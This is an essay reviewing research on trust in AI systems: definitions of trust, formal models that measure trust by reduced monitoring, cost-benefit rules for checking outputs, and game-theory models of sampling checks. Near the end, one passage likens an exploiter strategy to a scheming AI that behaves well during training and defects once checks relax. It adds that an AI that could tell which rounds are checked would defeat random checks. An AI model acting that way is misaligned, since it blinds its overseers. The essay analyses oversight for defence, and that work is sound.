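Part of the disagreement comes from using "trust" for two different states, which *In AI We Trust Incrementally* (Ferrario, Loi and Viganò, 2019) separates. The paper defines control as gathering or processing further information about how reliable a trustee is. Someone has simple trust in a trustee if they are willing to rely on it without control and plan to do so. Simple trust requires no belief about the trustee. Small children trust their parents this way, and so does a tourist who follows a stranger's gestures to a hotel without speaking the language.

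Reflective trust is the belief that the trustee is trustworthy, meaning that its properties give the trustor objective reasons to rely on it without control. Paradigmatic trust combines simple and reflective trust, and is probably what most people mean by "trust". A data scientist who helped build a prediction system, understands how it behaves and feels no need to test it further has paradigmatic trust in its predictions. The same person may have only simple trust that the system will serve the company's goals, if they know little about the business and just assume that it will.

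Reflective trust can also occur alone, when someone believes a trustee is trustworthy but checks it anyway. Ferrario and colleagues call this a deviant form of trust. They imagine two co-workers from countries that have been at war. Each has concluded from past work that the other is trustworthy, but neither can overcome an ingrained suspicion.

In this model, therefore, the strong thesis holds for simple and paradigmatic trust but not for reflective trust. Past checking is compatible with all three kinds. A project manager whose company once vetted a team of consultants can have paradigmatic trust in them today, as long as she stops controlling them on the present job. The distinction between kinds of trust may help explain why Pyae found almost no correlation between chatbot users' trust and their double-checking, since a question about trusting answers in general probably measures something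 closer to reflective trust.

"Deviant" is a misleading label for some of these cases, though. The co-workers check each other because of prejudice, but Bob may have a good reason to check. Suppose he believes the classifier is right 99 times in 100 but rereads a frail patient's scan because he believes a missed infection could kill the patient. Whether he has reflective trust depends on how we read the definition of trustworthiness. If a trustworthy system is one that people have some reason to rely on without control, Bob can think the classifier is trustworthy and still think the danger to the patient gives him a stronger reason to check. If it is one that people should, all things considered, rely on without control, then he does not think the classifier is trustworthy for this patient.

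Another difficulty is that simple trust requires a person both to be willing to rely on something without control and to plan to do so. A physician who would happily accept every label, but rereads them all because the hospital requires it, is willing but has no such plan. Under a strict reading of the definition, the physician therefore lacks simple trust.

### Which arguments apply to AI?

Whatever "trust" means, checking on people can offend them, and they may then work less hard. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied a related effect in a game between a principal and a worker. The worker started with 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the worker chose, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game. A purely selfish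 worker would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so a principal who expected selfishness would always impose the minimum.

Most workers gave less when the principal controlled them by imposing a minimum. With a minimum of 10 points, workers gave about 17.5 points on average, compared with about 23 when the principal left them free. A higher minimum also forced the least generous workers to give more, so it was not simply worse for principals. Most of the workers who reacted badly said they saw the decision to control them as a sign of distrust.

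The principals in this experiment set a limit in advance, much as a developer might forbid an AI agent to buy things, and had nothing to monitor afterwards. The result also concerns the workers' effort more than the principals' trust. It shows that control can make people less reliable, which gives managers a practical reason to use less of it even if monitoring and trust are compatible.

Software is not obviously vulnerable to this harm. A classifier gives the same label to the same image whether or not Bob rereads it, and it cannot take offence. A coding agent might act differently if its instructions revealed that someone was watching, but that would be a reason to watch less conspicuously rather than less often. The people who work with the software can still take offence. A colleague who wrote code with an agent's help may resent a line-by-line review as much as if they had written the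 code by hand.

Trusting people in the hope of improving them has no obvious counterpart with software either. Keren discusses parents who leave their teenage daughter in charge of the house, although she has let them down before, because they hope their trust will make her more responsible. Close supervision could spoil the attempt. A programmer who stops reading her agent's code does not give the agent a reason to write better code. She can therefore keep checking for as long as the checks are useful, without the time limits that therapists recommend for couples.

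Keren's argument about reasons applies partly to AI systems. Some reasons not to check on a friend concern respect, and these do not apply to a classifier. Others concern competence, and Bob can treat the classifier's record as a reason not to second-guess its labels. The comparison with Sandy fits chatbots poorly, because Sandy asks her listeners to take her word, while many chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes and that users should check important information. A user who reads that notice and then checks an answer is not turning down an invitation to take the chatbot's word.

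The argument from saved effort applies to AI with little change, because Nguyen designed his account to cover objects and technology. He and his wife keep a shopping list in a shared online document, and whoever is at the shop buys what is on it without asking who added each item or why. Questioning every entry would defeat the purpose of the list. Similarly, a programmer who reads every line her agent writes defeats the purpose of using an agent.

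But limited attention shows only that people must leave some things unquestioned. Whether a coding agent should be one of them depends on how reliable it is and how much harm its errors would do. Nguyen himself warns that people can be gullible about technology, building new devices and services into their lives too readily. He points out that the same openness that makes the shopping list convenient would let Google add or delete items, and that a service like Google Search can change without its users knowing. If the developer has since updated the agent, a hundred supervised tasks give a programmer weaker evidence about the next one than a hundred falls give a climber about a rope.

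Hardin's argument also applies if we set aside betrayal and keep the idea of accepting a risk by giving the agent discretion. It counts more strongly against some forms of monitoring than others. A programmer who approves each command leaves the agent almost no discretion and, if she reads the commands well, runs little risk, so on Hardin's view there is little room for trust. If she instead lets the agent work all night and reads the log in the morning, she has already taken the full risk of that work before she checks it, so reading the log does not show that she failed to trust the agent overnight.

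## Can trust be measured by how little one monitors?

Philosophers who connect trust with not checking usually describe the connection loosely, with phrases such as "minimal supervision", though a few have tried to quantify it. Checking is easier to observe than trust, but people also check more or less for reasons unrelated to trust, so a good measure would have to account for them.

### Taddeo's curve

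Mariarosaria Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010) analyses "e-trust", or trust in digital settings, mainly between software agents such as programs that buy and sell goods. Taddeo treats trust as a property of what two parties do together, whereas most accounts treat it as an additional relation between them. In an example Taddeo gave later, someone hears from a friend that the grocer's is closed and looks for another shop instead of walking over to check. The two people are communicating, and trust reduces the effort this takes.

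A buying program decides whether to trust a seller by calculating what share of the seller's past jobs of this kind succeeded and comparing it with a threshold. If it trusts the seller, it saves the resources it would have spent on supervision. Taddeo therefore measures e-trust by the resources the trustor still uses:

y = (1 − 2x)³

Here x is the level of resources, from 0 to 1, and y is the level of e-trust. A program that uses no resources scores 1 (full trust), one that uses half scores 0 (neutral), and one that uses them all scores −1 (complete distrust). Using a tenth reduces trust to 0.51. The power of three represents other circumstances, such as how urgent the task is. In a friendlier environment, where agents need less supervision, Taddeo uses a higher odd power, so the same supervision lowers trust more. With a power of five, using a tenth of the resources reduces trust to 0.33.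 When a program uses more than half of its resources, the higher power raises the score instead. At three-quarters, the score is −0.13 with a power of three and −0.03 with a power of five.

The shape of this curve is largely a stipulation, and nothing in the theory explains why trust should turn into distrust at exactly half. The formula also ignores what the trustor could gain or lose, although an hour of checking suggests much more wariness about a $50 purchase than about a $5 million one. Finally, it counts a program as fully trusting an unknown seller if the program deals with the seller without supervising it. This is not trust under Taddeo's own definition, because the program has not assessed the seller's record. The paper compares such a pair to Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who interact at first without trusting each other.

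### Adding the trustor's expectations

Loi and colleagues build on Taddeo's idea but compare the cost of monitoring with what the trustor expects to gain. In their example, a chief executive named Claire assigns her employees an innovation project. She estimates that the company will gain G = $150,000 if they complete it and lose L = $100,000 if they fail.

Before the project starts, Claire decides how much monitoring to do. The model represents this plan by its cost, m, which for Claire is $65,000. Her confidence that the project will succeed is p(m), a function of m because she would have a different level of confidence under a different plan. She thinks the chance of success is 60 per cent without monitoring and 86 per cent with $65,000 of it. Her stakes are then

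S(m) = p(m)G − (1 − p(m))L

which comes to 0.86 × $150,000 − 0.14 × $100,000 = $115,000. "Stakes" usually means how much someone could win or lose, but here it means the expected gain minus the expected loss. The formula does not deduct the cost of monitoring. The model applies only when the stakes are positive, which for Claire means a confidence above 40 per cent. The gain need not be selfish: if a physician cares about a patient, the patient's recovery counts as the physician's gain.

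Loi and colleagues require any measure of trust to satisfy two axioms:

- With the function p fixed, the more the trustor monitors, the less they trust.
- With monitoring fixed, the higher the stakes, the more they trust.

More monitoring makes Claire more confident and so raises her stakes, but this does not make the axioms conflict, because the model treats two reasons for greater confidence differently. If Claire becomes more confident because she has planned extra meetings, she has moved along the same curve p, and she trusts her team less. If she becomes more confident with the same meetings planned, perhaps because the team has just finished a similar project, the curve itself has moved up, and she trusts them more. G and L stay fixed in both cases, so the axioms do not imply that people trust more whenever more money is involved.

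### How fast trust falls

Infinitely many formulas would satisfy these axioms. To choose one, Loi and colleagues consider how much trust falls when the trustor adds a little monitoring. Writing t for the level of trust, they propose

dt/dm = −t^q / S(m)

The same increase in monitoring spending indicates a larger drop in trust when the stakes are low. Spending an extra $1,000 to supervise a job is a sign of more distrust if the expected gain is $5,000 than if it is $500,000. Because monitoring and stakes are both measured in dollars, the units cancel and trust is a pure number.

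The parameter q determines how the fall in trust depends on the current level of trust, t. When q = 1, the fall is proportional to t. Trust starts at 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the first dollar of monitoring has the same effect whatever q is. Once t is below 1, a higher q makes t^q smaller, so trust falls more slowly and is higher for any given amount of monitoring.

Solving the equation with t = 1 at m = 0 gives

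t(m) = e^(−I(m)) for q = 1

t(m) = [1 + (q − 1)I(m)]^(−1/(q − 1)) for q > 1

where I(m) is the integral of 1/S from 0 to m. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to 1/(1 + I(m)).

Suppose Claire's stakes were $115,000 no matter how much she monitored. Then *I* = 65,000/115,000, or about 0.57, and her trust would be about 0.57 for *q* = 1 and 0.64 for *q* = 2.

In fact her stakes depend on her monitoring. With no monitoring, she is 60 per cent confident of success and her stakes are only $50,000. Loi and colleagues assume that her confidence rises linearly, adding one dollar to her stakes for each dollar of monitoring, until she is certain of success at $100,000. Up to that point S(m) = $50,000 + m, so I is the natural logarithm of 115,000/50,000, or about 0.83. This gives lower levels of trust, including the 0.55 that Loi and colleagues report for q = 2.

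| Claire's trust at m = $65,000 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes constant at $115,000 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Stakes rising from $50,000 to $115,000 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

The results differ because the integral includes every lower level of monitoring, where the stakes are smaller and each dollar reduces trust more. The first $1,000 reduces trust by about two percentage points if the stakes start at $50,000, but by less than one if they are $115,000 throughout.

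The constant-stakes row describes an executive who would be 86 per cent confident with or without monitoring, whereas Claire is that confident only because she monitors. Both spend the same amount and expect the same chance of success, but Claire's trust is lower. Taddeo's curve would give them the same level of trust. Even an executive who was certain of success without monitoring would have a trust level of only 0.70 (for q = 2) if they spent $65,000 on monitoring anyway. Loi and colleagues accept this result and call such monitoring arguably irrational.

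### Applying the model to real people

A record of someone's monitoring is not enough to calculate their trust. Claire also has to estimate her gain, her loss and how confident she would be without monitoring, and researchers need a value for q. To find q, Loi and colleagues suggest asking her how much she would trust her team at two very low levels of monitoring, such as $100 and $200. She would then be rating her own trust, which the model was supposed to calculate.

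Claire would also have to report her trust to six decimal places, which no one can do. At $200 of monitoring, the model predicts a trust level of 0.996016 if q = 1 and 0.996024 if q = 2, yet the choice between these values of q changes her predicted trust at $65,000 from 0.43 to 0.55. Questions about larger sums would separate the values better, but asking about $65,000 would mean asking her for the final result.

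The straight line is another strong assumption. It lets researchers ask just one question about confidence, because it fixes in advance how much each dollar of monitoring helps. It can't describe a programmer who thinks $5 worth of tests would raise her confidence in a large job from 60 to 95 per cent. Loi and colleagues also offer an S-shaped curve, which requires two questions, but with the parameters they allow, it covers only people who think that, without monitoring, failure is more likely than success. The general theory allows other curves, but researchers would have to ask more questions to draw them.

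Measuring monitoring in money also makes comparisons difficult. Loi and colleagues note that $30,000 of a professor's time buys more supervision in a country where professors earn less, and that $1,000 of surveillance equipment buys more control once the technology gets cheaper. They therefore recommend comparing levels of trust only within the same context. This seriously limits comparisons for AI, because the cost of checking can change quickly. If a programmer replaces an hour of her own reading with an automated review that costs a few cents, she spends far less on monitoring but may trust the agent no more than before.

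The model also uses the monitoring someone plans, whereas usage records show what they did. Suppose the programmer plans to glance at the agent's log but notices an unfamiliar command and spends the afternoon tracing it. The record would show heavy monitoring, although she trusted the agent a lot when she started the task.

### Trust as efficient reliance

Ferrario applies these ideas to AI by asking what people want when they rely on it. They want appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and their own judgement when it is wrong. They also want to avoid wasting time and effort, and to base their reliance on what the system can do. Ferrario defines trust as the efficiency of appropriate reliance.

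Bob and his colleagues all rely on the classifier appropriately, but Bob puts far more time and effort into checking it. When they joke about this, he replies that "you can never be too sure". His colleagues get equally good results with less effort, so on this account they trust the classifier more.

Hospitals have a practical reason to care about this measure, whatever trust turns out to be, because they need to use physicians' time well. On this account, checking can also lower trust now and raise it later. Studying the classifier's technical details takes Bob time, which reduces his trust on that occasion, but what he learns may justify less checking in future. Ferrario proposes an experiment in which physicians repeatedly use a system with or without a tool that explains its predictions. Trust might fall at first, while physicians with the tool spend time exploring the explanations,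 and rise afterwards. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet systematically tested this way of measuring trust.

Monitoring less isn't always more efficient, though. Bob's colleagues are more efficient because they get the same results as he does in less time. Suppose instead that his extra ten minutes per scan catch errors that they miss, and that the benefit to patients outweighs the extra time. Bob would then be using the classifier more efficiently than his colleagues, but Loi and colleagues' model would still tend to assign him a lower level of trust because he monitors more. Ferrario can reply that trust measures efficiency only when reliance is appropriate, and that Bob's colleagues' reliance on the wrong labels is not. But as Ferrario also says, physicians usually can't tell whether a label is right when deciding whether to follow it. Researchers could therefore apply the measure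 only once they knew the correct diagnoses.

### The same behaviour for different reasons

Ferrario and Loi describe four physicians who use a medical AI. Two check it very little. One of these has used it many times, knows its patterns of error and has discussed its design with the engineers, while the other likes its interface or has heard colleagues praise it. The other two physicians check it a lot. One thinks it is useful but needs supervision, and the other started the job a few days ago and has no opinion of the AI yet. Someone who timed their checks could not distinguish between the two physicians in either pair.

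Taddeo gives a similar example of two bank customers who let their banks pay their bills without supervision. One has read reviews and knows his bank has always paid on time. The other picked a bank indiscriminately because he would rather not think about his bills.

Asking these people how confident they are, as Loi and colleagues' model requires, would help in some cases. The careful physician is probably more confident than the newcomer. But the enthusiast may be just as confident as the expert, and the model would then give them the same level of trust. This is acceptable if the aim is to measure how much people trust, not whether they have good reason to. The measure has a more serious problem when people cannot freely choose how much to check.

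### Too busy to check

A physician who has to get through forty scans by noon may have no time to check any of the classifier's labels. Ferrario and colleagues allow that she can still have simple trust, which requires no belief about the classifier, even if time pressure is why she doesn't check. They also think a lack of alternatives can make such trust reasonable. For example, a family in debt may have good reason to rely on a babysitter they know nothing about, although a richer family would not.

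In the stricter kind of trust that Ferrario and Loi consider ideal, people check less because they justifiably believe the system is trustworthy. A physician who wants to supervise the AI but is not free to do so lacks this kind of trust, even if he believes the AI is trustworthy, because that belief is not the reason he doesn't check.

Loi and colleagues reply that their measure will tend to be low in such cases, because a trustor who thinks poorly of the trustee has little confidence in success. This is true of people who monitor a little. For example, another executive might face the same possible gain and loss as Claire but be only 41 per cent confident without monitoring. If each spends $5,000 on monitoring, Claire's trust level is 0.91 and the other executive's is 0.48 (for q = 2).

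If neither monitors at all, however, both have a trust level of 1, because the formula sets trust at 1 whenever m = 0 and the stakes are positive, whatever the trustor's confidence. The axiom that higher stakes mean more trust therefore fails for people who don't check, including those who have no opportunity to. The busy physician would count as trusting the classifier fully even if she thought it was barely better than nothing.

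Measuring trust by how little one monitors leaves out how much one puts at risk. In the investment game, an economics experiment, researchers measure trust by how much money a player risks with a partner whose behaviour the player can't control. No player can monitor, so the model would assign a trust level of 1 to every player who expected to gain, whether they risked one dollar or ten. Loi and colleagues recognise that the economists' measure is incompatible with theirs.

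### When checking is useless

Loi and colleagues also consider a trustee who forgets or ignores corrections, so supervision has almost no effect. Someone might still use this trustee for simple tasks and not supervise, because the trustee is untrustworthy. If the trustee became more conscientious, feedback would start to work, and the trustor would have a reason to monitor more.

Loi and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness cannot simply be whatever makes it rational to monitor less. It can be rational not to supervise a hopeless person because doing so would waste money, but a trustworthy person has qualities, such as conscientiousness, that make it fitting to leave them alone. Loi and colleagues do not try to define "fitting", and they say their model measures trust, not trustworthiness.

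This reply defends their theory of trustworthiness but not the measure of trust. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to translate a letter into Finnish, a language they can't read. They would learn almost nothing from rereading the translation, so they send the letter, perhaps with serious misgivings. As long as they expect to gain on balance, the formula counts them as trusting the chatbot fully. But they didn't check because they can't read Finnish, so researchers would have to ask about their confidence to learn anything about their trust.

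### Obliged to check

Bob has the opposite problem because his hospital requires him to check. Ferrario replies that Bob's trust can still grow, because it also depends on his confidence. The formula supports this. With q = 2, if Claire had to spend $65,000 on monitoring but her confidence without monitoring rose from 60 to 70 per cent, her trust would rise from 0.55 to 0.62.

But it could never exceed 0.70, the level for someone who is certain of success and still spends $65,000. Required checks therefore limit how high measured trust can be. If a physician who never checked labels moved to a hospital that required it, their measured trust in the classifier would drop on the first day, even if their opinion of it stayed the same. This drop makes sense if trust means efficiency, since the new rule makes working with the classifier take more effort, but much less sense if the number is supposed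 to describe the physician's attitude.

Behaviour under a rule can still be some evidence of attitudes. Suppose the hospital requires ten minutes of checking per scan. If Bob spends exactly ten, he might have chosen ten minutes or less if he had been free to decide. If he spends fifteen, the extra five are his own choice and are better evidence of doubt. The physician with no time would have checked at least as much as she did if she had had more time, and possibly a great deal more.

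Researchers could ask physicians how much they would check without the rule or the deadline, but the answers would again be self-reports. A hospital could instead lift the rule for a random selection of low-risk scans and record how long Bob spends on them. This would show how much he chooses to check when an error would do little harm, though he might well check more for a frail patient.

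## How much checking is worth its cost?

Checking takes time, and most checks of a good system find nothing. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. For someone who uses a system repeatedly, it also depends on what the check reveals about later outputs and whether the people who build or run the system would behave differently if nobody checked.

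### A single output

Suppose the programmer's agent has changed the checkout page of an online shop. She thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the change contains a fault, which would lose the shop $500 in orders. Reading the change would take five minutes of her time, worth $5, and would reveal a fault 70 per cent of the time. She should read it if

error probability × chance that the check catches the error × loss avoided > cost of checking

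The left side is 0.02 × 0.7 × $500 = $7, so the check is worth its $5 cost. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it would save only $3.50 on average and would not be worth doing. The check breaks even at an error rate of about 1.4 per cent.

The loss avoided is the harm that catching the error would prevent, which may be much less than the harm the error could do. If an alarm would alert her to a broken checkout page within minutes, reading the change first might save only $20, so the check would be worthwhile only if more than a third of the agent's changes were faulty. If the change could leak customers' card details and cost the shop $50,000, she should read it before the page goes live even if only one such change in 6,000 is faulty.

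The calculation is also less reliable when the possible loss is severe. The programmer can learn from experience whether her agent errs 2 or 10 per cent of the time, but she is unlikely to learn whether it leaks data once in 6,000 changes or once in 60,000, and whether checking is worthwhile depends on that rate. A $50,000 loss might also close a small shop, so its owner has reason to spend more on checking than it saves on average, as people do when they buy insurance. For permanent and very harmful actions, always checking can be more sensible than relying on an estimate.

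Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a fuller version of the rule, in which the net gain from checking is

(1 − pₐ) × [(b + ℓ) × p_w − C_w] × φ(s) − C_v(s)

Here pₐ is the chance that the AI is right, b is the benefit of success and ℓ is the loss from failure. A check of effort s costs C_v(s) and finds an error with probability φ(s). A person who finds an error redoes the task at a cost of C_w and gets it right with probability p_w. If the programmer would need an hour worth $60 to rewrite a faulty change, and her version would work nine times in ten, catching the fault is worth 0.9 × $500 − $60 = $390. The $5 check then saves $5.46 on average, slightly more than it costs.

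This version also lets people choose how thoroughly to check. Huang and colleagues assume that each extra unit of effort finds fewer errors than the last, for example because φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs), where α measures how good the person is at finding errors. If five minutes of reading catches 70 per cent of errors, this formula implies that the first minute catches 21 per cent and the fifth only 8 per cent. If we ignore the cost of rewriting and the error rate is 2 per cent, the programmer does best to read for about three minutes and 40 seconds. At 1 per cent, she does best to read for about 45 seconds, which is slightly better than not checking, while reading for the full five minutes is worse than not checking. Below 0.8 per cent, she does best not to check at all.

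### When someone else bears the loss

The programmer might not lose the $500 herself. Huang and colleagues compare a worker, who decides how much to check, with the institution that employs the worker. In their main example, the worker would get a task right 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution. The institution also counts only 30 per cent of the worker's effort as a loss.

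If the worker hands the task to the AI without checking, the chance of success falls by ten percentage points and the worker loses 1.4 units. A worker who is poor at finding errors therefore gains by handing it over whenever the task would take more than 1.4 units of effort. At that point, the employer loses 2.6 units and saves 0.42. The worker makes this choice because they have less at stake than the employer, not because they have misjudged the AI or become lazy.

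In this model, it is best to delegate either every task or none, because each task delegated brings the same gain or loss. A slight change in the worker's ability, or a better AI, can therefore move them from doing everything by hand to delegating everything unchecked. If the AI were right 70 per cent of the time, the worker would lose only 0.7 units by delegating without checking, so more workers would do it, although the institution would still prefer their own work. When Huang and colleagues make each additional delegated task less beneficial to the worker than the last, the switch becomes gradual, but some workers still delegate more than the institution would like.

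Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on chest X-rays. One clinician, working alone, matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7 per cent of 38 cases. The AI alone did so in 36.8 per cent. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 39.5 per cent and took about a third less time. From this they infer that the clinician caught 9.3 per cent of the AI's errors. But with 38 cases, the difference between 36.8 and 39.5 per cent is a single X-ray. The inference also assumes that the clinician never overruled a correct answer, so the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how well clinicians check.

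Employers can reward checking if they can observe it, and the law can make those who skip checks pay for the damage. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves that if the penalty a developer expects for each defect equals the damage the defect does to others, the amount of checking that is cheapest for the developer is also cheapest for society. Suppose the programmer's company sells its code, and a fault costs a customer $500. If the company expects to pay only $100 of that, the five-minute check is worth $1.40 to the company but $7 to society. If customers win compensation for one fault in five, a payment of $2,500 per successful claim would raise the company's expected payment per fault to the full $500, provided the company can afford it.

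### Checkpoints in a long task

When an agent works through many steps, the user also has to decide which steps to check. An agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will get ten steps in a row right only about 35 per cent of the time. If the user checks only the final result, an early mistake may have spoiled all the later steps, but if she approves every step, she might as well do the task herself.

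Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents. Participants usually checked the result and, if it was wrong, searched the steps from the beginning, corrected the first mistake and waited for the agent to redo the rest. Zhou and colleagues then built a model to find the checkpoints that minimise the user's expected time, based on how long each of these stages takes and how likely the agent is to make an error at each step.

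In a test of a model for placing checkpoints, 48 people supervised a simulated agent at online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5 per cent less than the 265 seconds they took with one check at the end. Most of the gain came from early mistakes, for which the checkpoints reduced the time by about 29 per cent. They saved about 2 per cent of the time when the mistake came in the middle and added 4.5 per cent when it came late.

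However, the agent made a mistake in every pair of trials compared. When an agent makes no mistakes, extra checkpoints only take up time, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller, especially with a reliable agent. The model also includes only time, not other kinds of harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some high-stakes actions may need a mandatory check however accurate the agent is.

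### Checking less after a good run

Checking a sample of outputs makes sense only if one check can protect more than one output. If an agent makes unrelated mistakes in 1 per cent of its changes, finding one does nothing to prevent the next, so applying the rule for a single output means checking either every change or none. But some faults persist. After an update, the agent might start mishandling discount codes in every change it writes, and the first check to reveal this would prevent all the later errors.

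Factories faced this problem long before AI. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), from Bell Labs, describes a plan by the engineer H. F. Dodge for goods on a production line. The inspector examines every unit until a set number in a row are good, then examines only a fraction of them, and resumes full inspection after finding a defective one. A US military standard, *MIL-STD-1916*, also requires full inspection to resume if production stops for more than three operating days, or if the units or the conditions of production change. The equivalent for a coding agent would be to check every change again after a model update, even if the last hundred were fine.

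Suppose a user has 50 tasks. She checks every output until five in a row are good, then checks each later one with probability 0.1. If she finds no errors, she will make 5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 checks on average, or 19 per cent of the number needed to check everything. If a fault begins after she has switched to random checks and affects every output from then on, she will take 10 tasks on average to find it, and there is a 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent chance that she will miss it for at least 20 tasks.

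The right amount of checking depends on how often lasting faults begin. Suppose she checks a fraction p of outputs, each check costs c, each faulty output that gets through costs L, and a lasting fault begins with a small probability h at each task. The average cost per task is roughly cp + hL(1 − p)/p, which is lowest when p = √(hL/c). With $5 checks and $500 losses, checking one output in ten is best if a lasting fault begins about once in 10,000 tasks. If it begins once in 1,000, she should check nearly one in three. Because of the square root, if the loss is a hundred times larger, she should check only ten times as often, until she is checking everything.

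### A partner who waits to be trusted

Unlike a production line, a seller can take advantage of someone who has relaxed their checking. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) studies this problem with evolutionary game theory. In its model, 100 simulated players meet in pairs, earn payoffs over many rounds and tend to copy the strategies of players who earn more. One of the paper's examples is a shop's chatbot, which can recommend what suits the customer or push something more expensive.

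The pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players earn 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 2 and the other loses 1. Finding out what the partner did costs 0.25. Some players always cooperate and some always defect. Others play tit-for-tat, which means checking every round and copying the partner's last move. Han and colleagues add two strategies based on trust:

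- The sampler plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three. After that, the sampler cooperates and checks each round with probability 0.25, but returns to tit-for-tat for good on finding a defection.
- The exploiter cooperates until it has reached the same threshold, then always defects.

Over 50 rounds, two samplers earn about 0.93 per round each, compared with 0.75 for two tit-for-tat players, who check every round and lose some of their payoff each time. An exploiter who meets a sampler defects for four rounds on average before a check reveals it. It earns 2 in each of those rounds and nothing afterwards, or about 0.2 per round over the whole game, far less than it would have earned by continuing to cooperate.

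Occasional checking survives because an exploiter who is caught loses many rounds of cooperation, but this works only if a check comes soon enough. If samplers check 4 per cent of the time, an exploiter defects undetected for about 21 rounds and earns 0.90 per round. In a population split equally between the two strategies, exploiters would earn about 0.47 per round and samplers 0.23. If samplers checked 25 per cent of the time, they would earn 0.34 and exploiters 0.13.

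In Han and colleagues' simulations, sampling was the most common strategy when a check cost up to about 30 per cent of what a player earns from a round of mutual cooperation. When checks cost much more, most of the population defected. In games of about 20 rounds, exploiters took over when the payoffs were 1,000 times larger, because too few rounds remained for cooperation to make up for one very profitable betrayal. A long record of small, honest transactions is therefore a weak reason to skip checking a very large one.

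In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) extend the model to games in which cheating is less tempting, such as the stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does badly. With the same threshold, checking probability and number of rounds, sampling was common in all the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it was the most common strategy at intermediate checking costs, and adding the two trust-based strategies increased cooperation at every cost they tried. In the stag hunt, adding them made little difference, because players who always cooperated did well without checking.

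Reducing the checking probability from 0.25 to 0.04 lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in the games with less temptation to cheat. How often to check therefore depends partly on what the other side could gain by cheating, as well as on its record.

Perret and colleagues also let players defect by accident. Sampling helped cooperation most in the prisoner's dilemma when 2 or 3 per cent of moves were accidents, because samplers missed some of them and did not retaliate. Two tit-for-tat players could spend many rounds punishing each other for one mistake. Bob does not get this advantage from checking only some of his classifier's labels, because the classifier never retaliates, and any error he misses leaves a patient with the wrong label.

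The exploiter is more relevant to AI. Perret and colleagues compare it to a scheming AI system, which appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues others once they stop watching closely. In some ways the model makes the exploiter too strong, since the exploiter knows exactly when its partner will relax. But the exploiter can't tell which rounds its partner will check. An AI that could tell would behave well in only those rounds, so random checks would find nothing, no matter how many checks people made.

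### When developers respond to checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers as separate populations, because most AI users are not dealing with an equal who also checks them. Developers choose between making a safe system, which costs more, and an unsafe one, which brings a penalty. Users choose whether to use the system and how often to check it.

In the main example, a user gains 4 per round from a safe system and loses 0.8 per round from an unsafe one. A developer earns 4 when someone uses its system, and making it safe costs 0.5. Each pair interacts for ten rounds. The table shows the average payoffs per round when a check costs 0.5 and the penalty is 0.1. Users who sample start after three rounds with the same result, and then check with probability 0.25.

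| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe system | User's payoff, unsafe system | Developer's payoff, safe system | Developer's payoff, unsafe system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Check every round, use only if safe last time | 3.5 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| The same, but sample after three safe rounds | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
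| The same, but sample after three unsafe rounds | 3.5 | −0.32 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

If nobody checks, the developer earns an average of 3.9 from an unsafe system and 3.5 from a safe one. A user who checks stops using the unsafe system after the first round, which cuts the developer's average from that user to 0.39. On these numbers, a safe system is more profitable as long as at least 12 per cent of users check and the rest use it without checking, so a fairly small share of careful users can protect everyone else.

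But each of those careful users would be better off leaving the checking to others. When systems are safe, someone who never checks earns 4 and someone who samples earns 3.76. As people copy the more successful strategy, checking becomes rarer until unsafe systems become profitable again. A penalty above 0.5 removes this problem, because a safe system is then more profitable than an unsafe one even if nobody checks.

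Bashir and colleagues find three stable long-run outcomes for very large populations:

- Developers make unsafe systems and nobody uses them. This is stable if unsafe systems do users more harm than good.
- Developers make unsafe systems and everybody uses them. This is stable if such systems still benefit users on balance and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Developers make safe systems and everybody uses them. This is stable if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety.

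They conclude that the third outcome requires both penalties above the cost of safety and checks that users can afford. Their mathematics supports a slightly different claim. Once everyone uses safe systems, a high enough penalty keeps things that way whatever a check costs. Affordable checks matter for reaching that state, since a population that starts with harmful systems and no users can stay that way even when penalties are high.

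Low-cost checks can also partly make up for weak penalties. Bashir and colleagues simulated very large populations that began with an equal mix of strategies, and set the penalty at only 0.1. When checks cost little, all developers soon made safe systems. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, a quarter of what a safe system is worth to a user, most users stopped checking, developers switched to unsafe systems, and then people stopped using them.

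These thresholds depend on how people learn. In other simulations, 100 users and 100 developers learned by trial and error instead of by copying others. Most developers still made safe systems when a check cost 1, but safety collapsed at a cost of 2. When the simulated players experimented more, 56 per cent of developers made safe systems even at a cost of 2, because some users kept trying strategies that involved checking. The finding that safety falls as checks cost more is therefore better supported than any particular threshold.

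### Checks that miss and developers who change

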